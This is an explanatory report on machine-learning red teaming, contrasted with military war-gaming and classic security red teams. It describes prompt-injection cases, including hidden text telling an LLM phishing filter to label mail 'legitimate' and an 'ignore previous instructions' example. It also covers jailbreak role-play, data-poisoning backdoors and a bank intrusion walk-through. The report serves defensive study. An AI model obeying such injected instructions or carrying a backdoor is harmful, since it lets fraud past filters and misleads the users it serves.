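# Machine Learning Red Teaming: What It Is and How It Differs from Classic Red Teaming and Adversarial Testing

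## Models, the products built on them, and how they are attacked

A red team plays the adversary to find out how its own organisation could be beaten. Machine learning (ML) red teaming does this for products that contain learned models, which are programs that get their behaviour from training on examples. These products include spam filters, chatbots, and assistants that read a person's mail and act on it.

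A webmail service might use a large language model (LLM) to flag phishing, which is fraudulent email that tricks people into handing over passwords or money. An LLM is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and the service prompts it to label each incoming message "phishing" or "legitimate". A tester can send the model a list of forbidden requests, such as a racist joke or a recipe for a nerve agent, and count how many it fulfils. The tester can also play a criminal who wants a fraudulent message delivered, and try anything that criminal plausibly would, whether or not it involves the model.

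People call both of these red teaming. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes that the field lacks a clear definition of "AI red teaming", and its own definition covers both harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. This report uses "ML red teaming" for simulating a whole attack and "adversarial testing" for testing single rules. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) makes much the same distinction, and the phishing filter example comes from there. Fabian and Crisp both worked at Google, where Fabian ran the red teams.

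### The model and the system around it

The model is only the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The system is the model together with the software, data, tools, accounts and people around it. In the webmail service, the model may well belong to another company that sells access over the internet. The system includes the code that pastes each email into a request to the model, the mail server, any other checks on senders and links, the warning banner, and the staff who handle complaints. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also counts the training data and the processes for training, testing and deploying the model as part of the system.

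How much a weakness matters depends on the system. Fabian and Crisp point out that an attack that is fairly harmless against a model on its own can be catastrophic in a larger product, particularly one with access to sensitive data. For example, a model that repeats any text it is given may do little harm in a laboratory, but it can leak someone's emails if it is connected to their mailbox. Not every attack that works in a laboratory also works on a real product.

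A phishing campaign from early 2026 shows how other parts of a product can catch attacks that its model might miss. Microsoft (2026) traced a series of loan offers whose senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients saw an ordinary word, but a learned text filter, which typically splits text into familiar fragments, might see "fun", a stray symbol and "ding". Microsoft's detection rule for such characters matched roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. By Microsoft's own count, over 99 percent of the messages were also flagged by protections that did not depend on spotting the invisible characters, such as sender reputation or authentication checks. Someone testing only the text classifier could therefore have reported a serious weakness even though the product as a whole was only slightly vulnerable.

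### Safety policies and threat models

A safety policy is a developer's list of things a model must not produce or do, such as hate speech or help with weapons. The policy is separate from the mechanisms that enforce it, usually a combination of extra training, filters, and a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text). In the talk *AI red teaming tradecraft*, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues from Google and Google DeepMind give toxicity and bias as typical targets for people who test such rules one at a time.

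The webmail service's model could pass every test on the forbidden list and still let a fraudulent email through. It would only have to output the word "legitimate", which no rule against hateful or dangerous text forbids.

To find that failure, a tester has to start from the criminal. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Vassilev and colleagues add what the attacker knows, on a scale from full knowledge of the model and its training data ("white-box") to next to none ("black-box"). For models that generate text or images they also separate four capabilities:

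- sending queries to the model
- controlling material, such as web pages or documents, that the model will read
- controlling part of the training data
- changing the model itself

In a short threat model for the webmail service, the attacker could be a fraud gang that wants its messages in inboxes. The gang can send any email to any customer, so it controls some of what the model reads. It has no access to the training data, the model or the company's internal network. It knows that a model probably reads the mail, but not which one. It risks little, because a failed attempt means only one undelivered message. If any of these details changed, the likely attack would change too. For example, an engineer with a grudge and access to the training data would have options that are much harder to notice than sending email.

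### Six kinds of attack

Fabian and Crisp list six kinds of attack that they consider most realistic, based on threat intelligence (evidence of what attackers are doing) and Google's experience building AI systems.

Prompt attacks put instructions into text that a model will process, to make the model behave in ways its developer did not intend. In one classroom example, an LLM marks sentences as grammatically correct or incorrect, and a student appends an instruction to ignore previous instructions and say "correct".

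Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model gets them badly wrong, usually without a person noticing anything odd. Fabian and Crisp imagine a website that features photos of celebrities, which a model identifies by comparing faces. The attacker takes a selfie and works out which way to change each pixel to push the model towards error. Changing every pixel slightly in this way adds what looks like faint noise, and the model mistakes the attacker for a celebrity. The calculation requires a copy of the model, but an attacker without one can use a substitute, and the result works on the original reasonably often. The split word in Microsoft's phishing campaign is also an adversarial example, at least if the filter uses machine learning, because it disguises the input rather than giving the model instructions.

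Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. If a school trains a model to grade essays using past essays and their marks, an attacker who can edit those essays might insert the word "serendipity" into all the ones with top marks, and the model will learn to reward the word.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Poisoned data can create one, but Fabian and Crisp use the heading for attackers who alter the model directly. For example, a student could get hold of the essay grader and train it a little further so that any essay containing "Serendipity" earns the best grade. They also include the cruder danger that a model someone downloads to rate holiday photos may install malware, because many model file formats can carry executable code.

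Research cited in 2023 put the share of a dataset an attacker must poison at 0.01 percent, but later experiments succeeded with less. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. No attack succeeded with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker who can publish a few hundred web pages might therefore have enough. The researchers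 chose this crude behaviour because it is easy to measure, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

Training data extraction gets a model to reproduce text it memorised in training. Suppose an email service trains its autocomplete on customers' mail. Someone types "John Doe has missed a lot of work lately because", and the model completes the sentence with the job interviews John mentioned in emails to friends.

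Fabian and Crisp use the term exfiltration for stealing a model, whether by copying its file or by imitating what it does. In one of their examples, a rival sets up a copycat service, forwards its customers' questions to the original, stores the answers, and eventually trains its own model on the questions and answers. In another, the rival sends a phishing email to an engineer, moves through the company's network to reach a colleague with access to the model, and copies it. The second attack uses no technique specific to machine learning, and Fabian and Crisp expect most attacks on real AI systems to be of this "run-of-the-mill" sort.

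### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

For each message, the phishing filter sends the model an instruction to classify the email, followed by the email itself. Fabian and Crisp describe an attack in which the phisher adds a paragraph, in white text on a white background, instructing any LLM that reads it to classify the message as legitimate. The recipient sees blank space, but the model receives the paragraph with the rest of the email and may treat it as part of its instructions.

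This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the wishes of its user or developer. It works because instructions and data reach an LLM through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Unlike databases, LLMs do not yet have a dependable way to separate instructions from data. Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem can't be solved once and then left alone.

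The white paragraph was hypothetical in 2023, but criminals have since sent a real email that uses the technique. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer found an email from 6 September 2025 that posed as a Booking.com invoice. It contained hidden text that instructed an "LLM" to classify it as "benign" and supplied a risk rating of low. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of LLM-based phishing detectors, found such injections effective in controlled experiments, against existing detection systems and on real phishing sites.

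It is less clear how often these attacks succeed against working mail filters. A researcher described a milder trick to IT Brew, in which phishers pad their messages with a newsletter or a whole romance novel in tiny type, and said, "We did not see it work". Google searched archived pages from the open web for injections and found mostly pranks and crude experiments, though malicious injections increased by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

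A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character to write a phishing email. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, which distinguish the two by their target. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. If the application doesn't combine the two, the attack isn't prompt injection.

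The victim often differs as well. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, demonstrated an email with invisible text that made Google's assistant Gemini add a fake security warning to its summary of the message. The victim of such an attack would be the innocent user who clicked "summarise", whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The two kinds of attack can still overlap, because hidden text may itself contain a jailbreak, and the student with the grammar checker is both the user and the injector.

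### Categories of harm

Computer security traditionally sorts harm into three types. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that data and software stay as their owners intend, and availability means that a service works when people need it. An attacker who gets a mail assistant to forward private messages breaches confidentiality. The white paragraph that changes "phishing" to "legitimate" breaches integrity. An example for availability is a website in Google's search that used a hidden instruction to lure AI readers to a page that streams endless text, apparently to waste their resources.

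For ML products, Brunner and colleagues add privacy and abuse, which is the misuse of a product's features. For example, a paying customer might use the webmail service's writing assistant to draft ten thousand scam emails. The customer is allowed to log in, no secrets leak, nobody has tampered with the software and the servers stay up, yet people who receive the emails lose money. The older headings don't fit this case well because they cover harm to the system and its users, and the victims here are outsiders. Vassilev and colleagues add a similar category for generative models called misuse enablement, which means getting round restrictions that the owner has placed on a model's use.

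Brunner and colleagues define privacy by what users expect. John Doe's email provider was entitled to store his mail, and the person who typed the half-sentence was using autocomplete normally, but John had no reason to expect that his job search would appear in a stranger's draft. Vassilev and colleagues instead use "privacy" for leaks in general, including the theft of a model's parameters, which a traditional security team would call a confidentiality problem.

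What counts as abuse is partly a matter of judgement. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which govern payments to outsiders who report flaws, exclude harm that people could already do with other tools, such as getting an AI product to answer a dangerous question when the answer is already online. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the dedicated AI programme that Google opened in October 2025 put security and abuse rewards into a single table. Jailbreaks and prompt injections were out of scope, though Google still encouraged researchers to report them.

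## Military origins: playing the enemy and challenging the plan

For about two centuries, armies have asked their own officers to play the enemy, but the phrase "red team" dates from the Cold War. Accounts of red teaming's origins tend to begin either with Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, which are good evidence of the practice's age, or with American simulations of the early 1960s, which are good evidence of where the name came from.

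### The practice and the name

In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, published rules for a *Kriegsspiel*, or war game, which the army adopted for training. Two groups of officers commanded red and blue blocks on a detailed map, each block standing for a body of troops. They gave their orders to an umpire, who worked out the results with dice and tables and showed each side only what its troops could have seen. Officers had to try their plans against an opponent who was trying to win, so they could not simply assume, as they could on paper, that the enemy would do what suited them.

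American officers were doing much the same well before anyone spoke of red teams. Admiral Chester Nimitz, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Joint Force Experimentation for Great-Power Competition*, said that players at the Naval War College had gamed the war with Japan so many times beforehand that only the kamikaze attacks surprised him. He was probably being generous to the college, where he had studied. In American war plans of those years, Japan was "Orange" and Britain was "Red", so red did not yet mean the enemy in general.

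That changed in the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Around the same time, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, set up a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should win an order for an experimental aircraft. Brunner and colleagues said at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023 that the US military coined the term, which is about right, although McNamara and many of RAND's analysts were civilians.

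McNamara's red team argued about a decision, and nobody on it played the Soviet Union. Even in its first years, the term "red team" covered this kind of work as well as acting as an opponent.

### Simulating an opponent and challenging a plan

Both jobs have been called red teaming ever since. In the first, a red team plays an opponent in an exercise and tries to beat its own side. In the second, it looks for weak reasoning in its own side's plans and may not play an opponent.

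The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) covers both playing the enemy and challenging the plan. The board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, used the term "red team" for any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes or assumptions. Such groups included "surrogate adversaries", devil's advocates and general advisory boards.

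One of its surrogate adversaries was the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, which looked for cheap ways to defeat American missile defences. An earlier task force had worried in 1992 that officials were neglecting unsophisticated countermeasures, so the programme gave each problem to about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees who had no special knowledge of missile defence and no classified information about the system. They worked with commercial software, ordinary electronics and standard machine tools, and several of their devices flew in real flight tests. The simulation was informative because these restrictions matched what a fairly poor adversary would know and own. The board was unsure, though, whether the programme had much influence on missile defence.

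The board cited a commission on ballistic missile threats that Donald Rumsfeld chaired in 1998 as an example of a devil's advocate. Without building missiles or simulating a war, its members examined the same data as the intelligence agencies, considered other paths that hostile states might take, and came to different conclusions about the threat.

Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, explains why an organisation might need to challenge its plans as well as play the enemy. A war game tests a plan against what an adversary might do, but the plan can do well in the game and still rest on a false belief about allies, supplies or politics. Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team of US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. Its planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after international troops left, and that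 Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. The red team disputed both assumptions. The planners accepted that it might be right, but they had no procedure for writing an alternative plan unless ordered to, and no duty to show the alternatives to the decision-maker.

Later events supported the team's view: Assad held on until December 2024, and the Afghan army collapsed in August 2021. A former member chose to tell these two cases, so they are little evidence of how often such teams are right. But they show a kind of error that a simulated battle with the Taliban could easily have missed, since the umpires would probably have given the Afghan army the strength that the plan assumed.

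The second job, challenging the plan, is hard to define narrowly. *Red Teaming* (Longbine, 2008), a monograph by an Army major, called the term a "relatively new buzzword" with no common definition. Its opening example of red teaming is the Oakland Athletics, a baseball team whose manager used statistics to find players that traditional scouts had undervalued. The Athletics had no red team, and nobody took the role of an opponent. If this counts as red teaming, so does almost any case in which someone questions conventional wisdom and turns out to be right.

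### The Army's school and its definition

The second job grew rapidly after 2001. In response to the 11 September attacks, the CIA set up a Red Cell to think about terrorism in unconventional ways. In 2003, the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to teach red teaming in its colleges and write down the best methods. Gerber recounts that commanders in the occupation of Iraq had overestimated the local security forces and failed to foresee the growth of sectarian violence.

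The Army responded by opening the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Accounts of its founding date range from 2004 to 2006. According to a newspaper story that Information Security News circulated in 2006, the school was established in 2005 and started its first course in January 2006. It had 228 graduates by July 2009, according to UFMCS's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009). Its main course for team leaders took 18 weeks and covered critical thinking, foreign cultures, negotiation and the theory of complex situations. Shorter courses took two, six or nine weeks.

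The definition of red teaming that Brunner and colleagues showed at DEF CON comes from this military community. Their slide describes a structured and iterative process in which trained people give an organisation an independent means to "continuously challenge" its plans, activities and ideas, with the "operational environment" in view. The slide credits only the US military, but a Small Wars Journal article traces the definition's characteristic phrases to a 2005 paper by Gregory Fontenot, a retired colonel who ran the school, and to work by Gallegos and Smith the following year.

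Each of these terms answers a way in which criticism goes wrong:

- **Structured** means that the team works to a method and a stated purpose. Members of the Defense Science Board's task force recalled that the red teams they had served on rarely received a clear objective.
- **Iterative** means that the team returns to a plan after the planners have changed it, since a correction can bring in new mistakes.
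- **Trained** members know techniques for finding hidden assumptions, and they know how to deliver bad news. The board warned that many very talented people have the wrong temperament for the work.
- **Independent** members can reach conclusions that the plan's owners dislike.
- **Continuous** challenge starts early. Staff at US Joint Forces Command told the board that they needed red teams before anyone had committed large sums, "and therefore egos / careers", to an idea.
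- **The operational environment** is the military's term for all the conditions that affect a commander's forces and decisions. It ties the criticism to circumstances the plan will actually meet.

The slide leaves out some words of the definition. The U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) contains the full version of a nearly identical sentence, in which the team serves "commanders" and looks at plans from the viewpoint of partners and adversaries. If the original ended the same way, the slide omits its only mention of an enemy. Even the full sentence describes people who examine plans, whereas the next slide defines red teaming as "end-to-end adversarial simulation". Brunner and colleagues thus took their definition from the military job of challenging plans and their practice from the job of playing the enemy. Independence, training and a clear purpose matter in both jobs,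 but the definition does not require the team to attack anything.

The Army also softened its wording. By 2008, in the version Longbine quotes, it had replaced "continuously challenge" with "fully explore alternatives", and it kept that change in the 2014 version. In a 2009 briefing, the school promised graduates who could question a plan "without being a disruptive force". This approach was sensible for officers who had to share an office with the planners, but it also suggests that the planners would accept little disruption.

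Other institutions followed the Army. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2015), a review of *Red Team* by the political scientist Micah Zenko, mentions a school at Shrivenham that is the British equivalent of the one at Leavenworth. The UK Ministry of Defence issued *A Guide to Red Teaming* in 2010. A University at Albany glossary (2019) that cites the guide adds a green team for the defender's allies and a brown team for parties that begin on neither side. In 2016 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff published guidance on red teams for commanders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* (2016) summarises the teams' role as a check on complacency and groupthink.

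The school closed in 2021. Coffee or Die, a magazine that covers the military, reported that the Army wanted the school's $2.5 million budget for other priorities. Gerber writes that many commands kept "red cells" to imitate adversaries but gave up the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. Meanwhile, people in computer security had adopted the term "red team" mainly for imitating an adversary.

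### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a military red team concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise held before the Leavenworth school existed. It cost $250 million and, according to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, involved over 13,500 service members at 25 locations, along with computer-simulated forces. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept in which American forces would use superior information to win quickly. The scenario, set in 2007, pitted a US task force (Blue) against a renegade commander in the Persian Gulf (Red).

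Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played the Red commander. He gave his account in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002). The Pentagon released part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive requested it (National Security Archive, 2024).

Van Riper planned to obscure Red's relations with its government and with terrorist groups, keep Blue's forces out of the region, and use weapons and methods that Blue could not easily match. Because Blue could intercept electronic communications, Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier and used flashing lights instead of radio to launch aircraft. Van Riper gave subordinates general orders and let them act on their own.

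Blue then issued a declaration with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper assumed Blue would attack at the deadline. On 26 July, Red rehearsed its own strike with about two-thirds of the aircraft it intended to use. Blue did not react, although a Blue assessment had already noted signs that Red was training for a near-simultaneous missile attack on an important ship. Red struck first, with missiles from land, sea and air. By the usual count, it sank sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier.

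The exercise's controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the controllers worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

The controllers had constrained Red from the start. Blue's forces moved into the Gulf during a 17-day "time jump" before play began, when Red could not lay mines or fire on arriving ships. Red could not start any significant attack at night, and a later version of the rule stated that Red would not initiate combat on land "but Blue may". From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to the officer playing Red's chief of staff. Red units had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. The controllers forbade Red to use chemical weapons and scripted the surrender of two islands that Blue lacked the strength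 to take. Until the Red commander's scheduled death on 9 August, they also gave Blue his location, because Blue's own sensors could not find him.

The officers in charge had to fit the simulated battle around live troops, who were due to carry out landings and parachute drops at fixed times. General Peter Pace argued that if Blue stayed dead after the first day, everyone would sit idle for the other thirteen days. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who ran the exercise, said that Van Riper had been free in some parts and constrained in others so that the experiment could go ahead. A spokesman for the command maintained that the exercise had validated its main concepts.

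Pace's argument supports refloating the ships, since a second round, with Blue warned and Red free to try something else, might have taught both sides more than two weeks of waiting. The argument does not justify ordering Red to reveal its radars, because after that no one could learn from the exercise whether Blue would have found them. Van Riper concluded that the result was "preordained" from at least 31 July. He had an interest in saying so, but Joint Forces Command later conceded that its constraints had scripted the end state.

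Red's early victory is also weaker evidence than it looks. Blue's ships were unrealistically close to shore, partly because of the planned landings, and software faults hampered their defences. One fault kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When a retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles, Blue lost just one ship fewer, but this corrected for only one of the faults. The attack showed a plausible way for Blue to lose, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that loss was.

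The Defense Science Board, in its study of red teaming, judged that Millennium Challenge had been "more demonstration than experiment". The board's *Joint Experimentation* (2003) deals only with the exercise's results. Board members were impressed that technicians had linked more than 50 simulations and that a small group of specialists had quickly turned an existing headquarters into an effective joint one. They were not convinced that the exercise had revealed much new about how to carry out "effects-based operations", one of the central ideas under test, and they could not tell how far Red had been able to contest Blue's entry to the region. Most of the useful findings concerned matters that did not depend on an opponent free to choose its own actions.

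### Independence

Van Riper planned with considerable independence. He hid his intentions even from the former ambassador who played Red's head of government, and filters removed the true positions of Blue's forces from his computers. But he had no say over the umpires. Joint Forces Command had developed the concept, ran the exercise, controlled the rulings on each battle and reported the results, whereas in Reisswitz's game the umpire belonged to neither side.

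A red team can therefore think freely and still have little independence if the people whose work it tests can change the rules or rewrite the outcome. Some limits are unavoidable, but they do less damage when someone records them. Van Riper's report lists each constraint and rates how much it weakens the conclusions. It rates the exercise's slanted news coverage "minor" and the loss of a thinking enemy after 29 July "very significant".

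Red teams can also be too independent. The Defense Science Board found that they fail when the bureaucracy captures them, when they are so far from decisions that managers dismiss them as "just another sideline critic", or when they lose managers' trust by leaking. It recommended "independence with accountability". The team should answer to someone outside the programme it is challenging who is senior enough to act on its findings.

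The board's model was a Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in American missile submarines since the early 1970s. Its staff had stable funding, detailed access to the submarine programme and freedom to criticise it. They reported to a senior official outside that programme's chain of management who could order corrections. In missile defence, red teams that studied the system's inherent weaknesses needed to exchange information constantly with its builders, but the board found that this cooperation had been hard to sustain despite good intentions.

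The Leavenworth graduates worked for the commander or the chief of staff, which gave them access, but the Army tracked red teaming as an extra qualification rather than a career. This put their independence at risk, because an officer who spent two years finding fault with colleagues' plans would then go back to working alongside them, or for them. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* warns of a less obvious threat to independence, which is that commanders use their red teams only to explain foreign adversaries and populations, never to examine the commanders' own units. Outside evaluators at AI companies face similar questions about access, reporting lines and who sets the limits on their work.

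## Classic red teaming in computer security

Computer security specialists adopted the first of the two military jobs, playing the enemy. They began by attacking single machines in the 1960s. By 1997 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was breaking into the Pentagon's networks without warning the people who ran them.

### Tiger teams

Early computers generally ran one person's program at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use a machine at once, so one user's secret files could be in the same memory as another user's program. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the US military's concern with computer security to this change. RAND made some early attempts to get around the controls on such systems for the government. By 1972 the groups who did this work were known as "tiger teams", and a panel advising the Air Force reported that they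 had succeeded every time.

Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who commissioned that panel, served on several tiger teams himself. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) explains that a team would log in as a legitimate user with access to a small part of the information, then try to reach the rest. Each time, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. On an IBM machine that held sensitive procurement files, the team asked for the password file by name, and the computer printed every user's password.

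The Multics system had a strong reputation for security and the best design that Schell's teams encountered. They still broke in and added a trap door to the manufacturer's master copy, hiding fewer than 10 instructions among 100,000 to bypass the security checks. The manufacturer could not find the trap door, even knowing that it existed and how it worked, and distributed it to every Multics installation. The team also erased its tracks from the audit record. When the manufacturer corrected the flaws the team had reported, the corrections created a new flaw, and the team used it to get in again. The Air Force published its evaluation of Multics in 1974, and Karger and Schell returned to it in *Thirty Years Later*.

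Schell concluded that a team's failure to break into a system does not show that the system is secure. New testers kept finding holes that earlier ones had missed, and a real attacker needs only one. The Multics case supports this conclusion, although Schell had a stake in it. He had proposed an alternative, a small "security kernel" whose design could be proved sound, and the Air Force had just ended its work on the idea.

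These teams tested whether a machine's controls would hold. They did not imitate a particular enemy or try to find out whether anyone on duty would notice an intruder.

### Eligible Receiver 97

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, used a series of exercises called Eligible Receiver to test how the Pentagon handled crises. NSA director Kenneth Minihan wanted the 1997 exercise to include a real attack on military networks. *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (Kaplan, 2016) reports that getting permission took a year. The NSA's lawyers pointed to a 1990 presidential directive that allowed such tests with the Secretary of Defense's written consent. Their one restriction was that the team use only commercially available equipment and software, not the agency's secret tools.

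The 25 members of the red team played hackers from North Korea and Iran who wanted the United States to lift sanctions. The exercise included both real and simulated attacks, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's briefing slides, *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*. The attacks on power and emergency telephone systems in eight cities and on the island of Oahu were simulated, though analysts based them on weaknesses they had assessed. In one of these, the planners scripted an internet message warning of a fault in the 911 emergency number. They expected people to overload the number by calling to check it, as an NSA official explained in Ellis (1998), *Defense Exercises Test U.S. Ability to Deter Cyber Attack*. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, describes a physical part of the exercise, little known for two decades, in which role-players hijacked a ship.

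The red team's attack on the military's own computers was real. It began on 9 June, after three and a half months of preparation. The planners had allowed two weeks, but the team needed only four days. On the first day, it broke into the centre that would transmit the president's orders in wartime. Many computers had no password, and others used "password" or "12345". Two NSA employees found more passwords by searching through rubbish. The Joint Staff's intelligence directorate was the hardest target, but the team got in after a member phoned, claimed to be from the IT department and asked for the password.

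On most systems, the team only left a marker to show it had been there. On some, it altered messages, deleted files and reformatted hard drives. One officer wrote "I don't trust my command-control" in an email to his commander, which the red team intercepted.

The exercise revealed at least as much about the defenders as about their computers. Kaplan reports that only a few officers realised an attack was under way, and that just one person in the department, a technical officer in a Marine unit, responded effectively, by taking a server offline. According to the Joint Chiefs' slides, the department had little ability to detect attacks and no structure for coordinating its defence. At the debriefing, John Hamre, the new deputy secretary of defense, asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody knew.

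In Millennium Challenge, umpires decided whether Red's missiles had hit, but the NSA's team needed no umpires because it either got into a computer or did not. The NSA exercise is therefore strong evidence about the military's networks, but much weaker evidence about the power grid, which nobody attacked. Minihan also had an interest in alarming results, since he was seeking a larger budget for this kind of work. Two weeks after an NSA official briefed Congress, Minihan (1998) told senators in *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure* that fewer than thirty people with little money could do considerable damage to poorly protected systems, which was a fair summary of what the team had done.

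A real intrusion soon gave the exercise's findings some support. In February 1998, intruders got into military systems through a well-known software flaw, in an incident code-named Solar Sunrise. Officials wondered whether it was connected with impending operations in the Gulf, but the FBI traced it to two 16-year-olds in California, who may have had a mentor abroad. The Joint Chiefs concluded that detection was still inadequate and that they still could not reliably tell who was attacking. Kaplan also reports that during the exercise the red team came across strangers using French internet addresses, whom he takes for foreign spies. The addresses alone are weak evidence of that, because intruders can hide their origin by passing through computers in several places, as the Solar Sunrise intruders did.

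In December 1998 the Pentagon created its first joint command for defending computer networks, which eventually became part of US Cyber Command. Martelle writes that Eligible Receiver led directly to the command, although Solar Sunrise was also a reason for the change.

### An engagement from start to finish

Suppose a large European bank wants to know whether a criminal gang could steal money through its payment system.

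The bank first appoints a control team, perhaps the head of security and two senior colleagues, to manage the test. The control team and the red team agree that the goal is to send a payment to an outside account. To avoid any real loss, the payment will be one cent and the account will belong to the bank. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs such tests at large financial institutions, calls these goals "flags".

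They also write the rules of engagement. The red team may lie to staff by phone and email, but may not threaten them or contact their families. It may talk its way into an office, but not break a lock. It must not copy customers' records, and it must call the control team at once if a system starts to fail. The testers carry a signed letter of authorisation because much of this work would be a crime without the bank's permission. The blue team, who defend the bank's systems, know nothing about the test. Even at this stage, the bank may learn, for example, that nobody has a complete list of the computers its payments depend on.

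In reconnaissance, the red team collects information about the target. It learns from job advertisements which software the bank uses, and from professional networking sites who works in the payments department. It also finds the login page for remote workers and searches old data leaks for employees' passwords. The blue team can see almost none of this, because most of it happens on other people's websites. The bank learns how much an outsider can find out, and can easily remove some of it, such as an overly detailed job advertisement.

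To gain initial access, the red team emails a payments clerk a link to a copy of the remote login page. The clerk types in a password and approves the login on a phone. The blue team might now have an alert about the suspicious web address, or a report from a colleague who received the same email and didn't believe it. In a company with thousands of employees, somebody will probably fall for a good email eventually, so the clerk's mistake reveals little. It is more useful to learn whether the colleague reported the email, how long the report took to reach an analyst, and whether the analyst then looked for other recipients.

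If every attempt at entry fails, the control team can give the red team a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's account, so that the bank can still test its internal defences. The bank can't then treat the rest of the attack as proof that an outsider could have got that far.

Next the red team moves through the network. The clerk's account can prepare payments but not release them. On a shared drive, the testers find a maintenance script containing an administrator's password, and they use it to reach a server where supervisors log in. Each step resembles ordinary work because the team is using real accounts. The blue team's best chance is to notice an unusual pattern, such as a clerk's laptop connecting to servers it has never contacted before. This stage tests the barriers between parts of the bank and whether analysts connect several minor alerts into one incident.

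If an analyst does notice the attack, the control team wants to see a realistic response, but it can't let the blue team shut down the payment system or call the police over a drill. Under the European rules, it must contain the escalation and propose a way to continue without revealing the test. A similar problem arose during Eligible Receiver, when NSA security staff began investigating the agency's own lawyer for espionage because he was keeping odd hours. Officials told one security officer the truth and instructed that officer to pretend to investigate until the exercise ended.

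Using the clerk's account and a supervisor's, the red team prepares the one-cent payment and tries to release it. This tests whether controls outside the security department work. A fraud analyst might hold the payment because the recipient is new, or the system might require the supervisor to approve it from a particular office. In either case, the red team has taken over several accounts but cannot steal anything. If the payment goes through, the bank has strong evidence that an attacker could steal money, and it knows how many days the red team spent inside before anyone noticed, if anyone did.

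Finally, the control team tells the blue team about the test, and both sides write reports, compare timelines and replay the attack step by step. The red team might have recorded using the administrator's password at 10:14, while the blue team recorded an alert at 10:16 that an analyst dismissed as routine maintenance. The bank then knows that the alarm worked but the procedure for handling it did not, so buying another alarm would not help. The two teams may also repeat an attack together while the defenders adjust their tools, which practitioners call "purple teaming".

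Red teams need evidence to support their reports, and they may face pressure to change them. After Eligible Receiver, the head of the red team, Michael Sare, brought photographs of discarded password lists and recordings of officers giving their passwords to strangers. His draft also said that the team had cracked the password of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a four-star general, but Minihan had the line removed to avoid annoying him.

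### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

The bank could have bought two cheaper services. In a vulnerability scan, software checks the bank's machines for known flaws, such as missing updates. In a penetration test, people look for exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems and usually exploit them to prove they are real.

| | Vulnerability scan | Penetration test | Classic red team |
|---|---|---|---|
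| **Goal** | List known flaws | Find exploitable flaws | Achieve what a particular attacker wants |
| **Scope at the bank** | Machines the scanner can reach | For example, the payments website | Staff, offices and systems on any permitted route to a payment |
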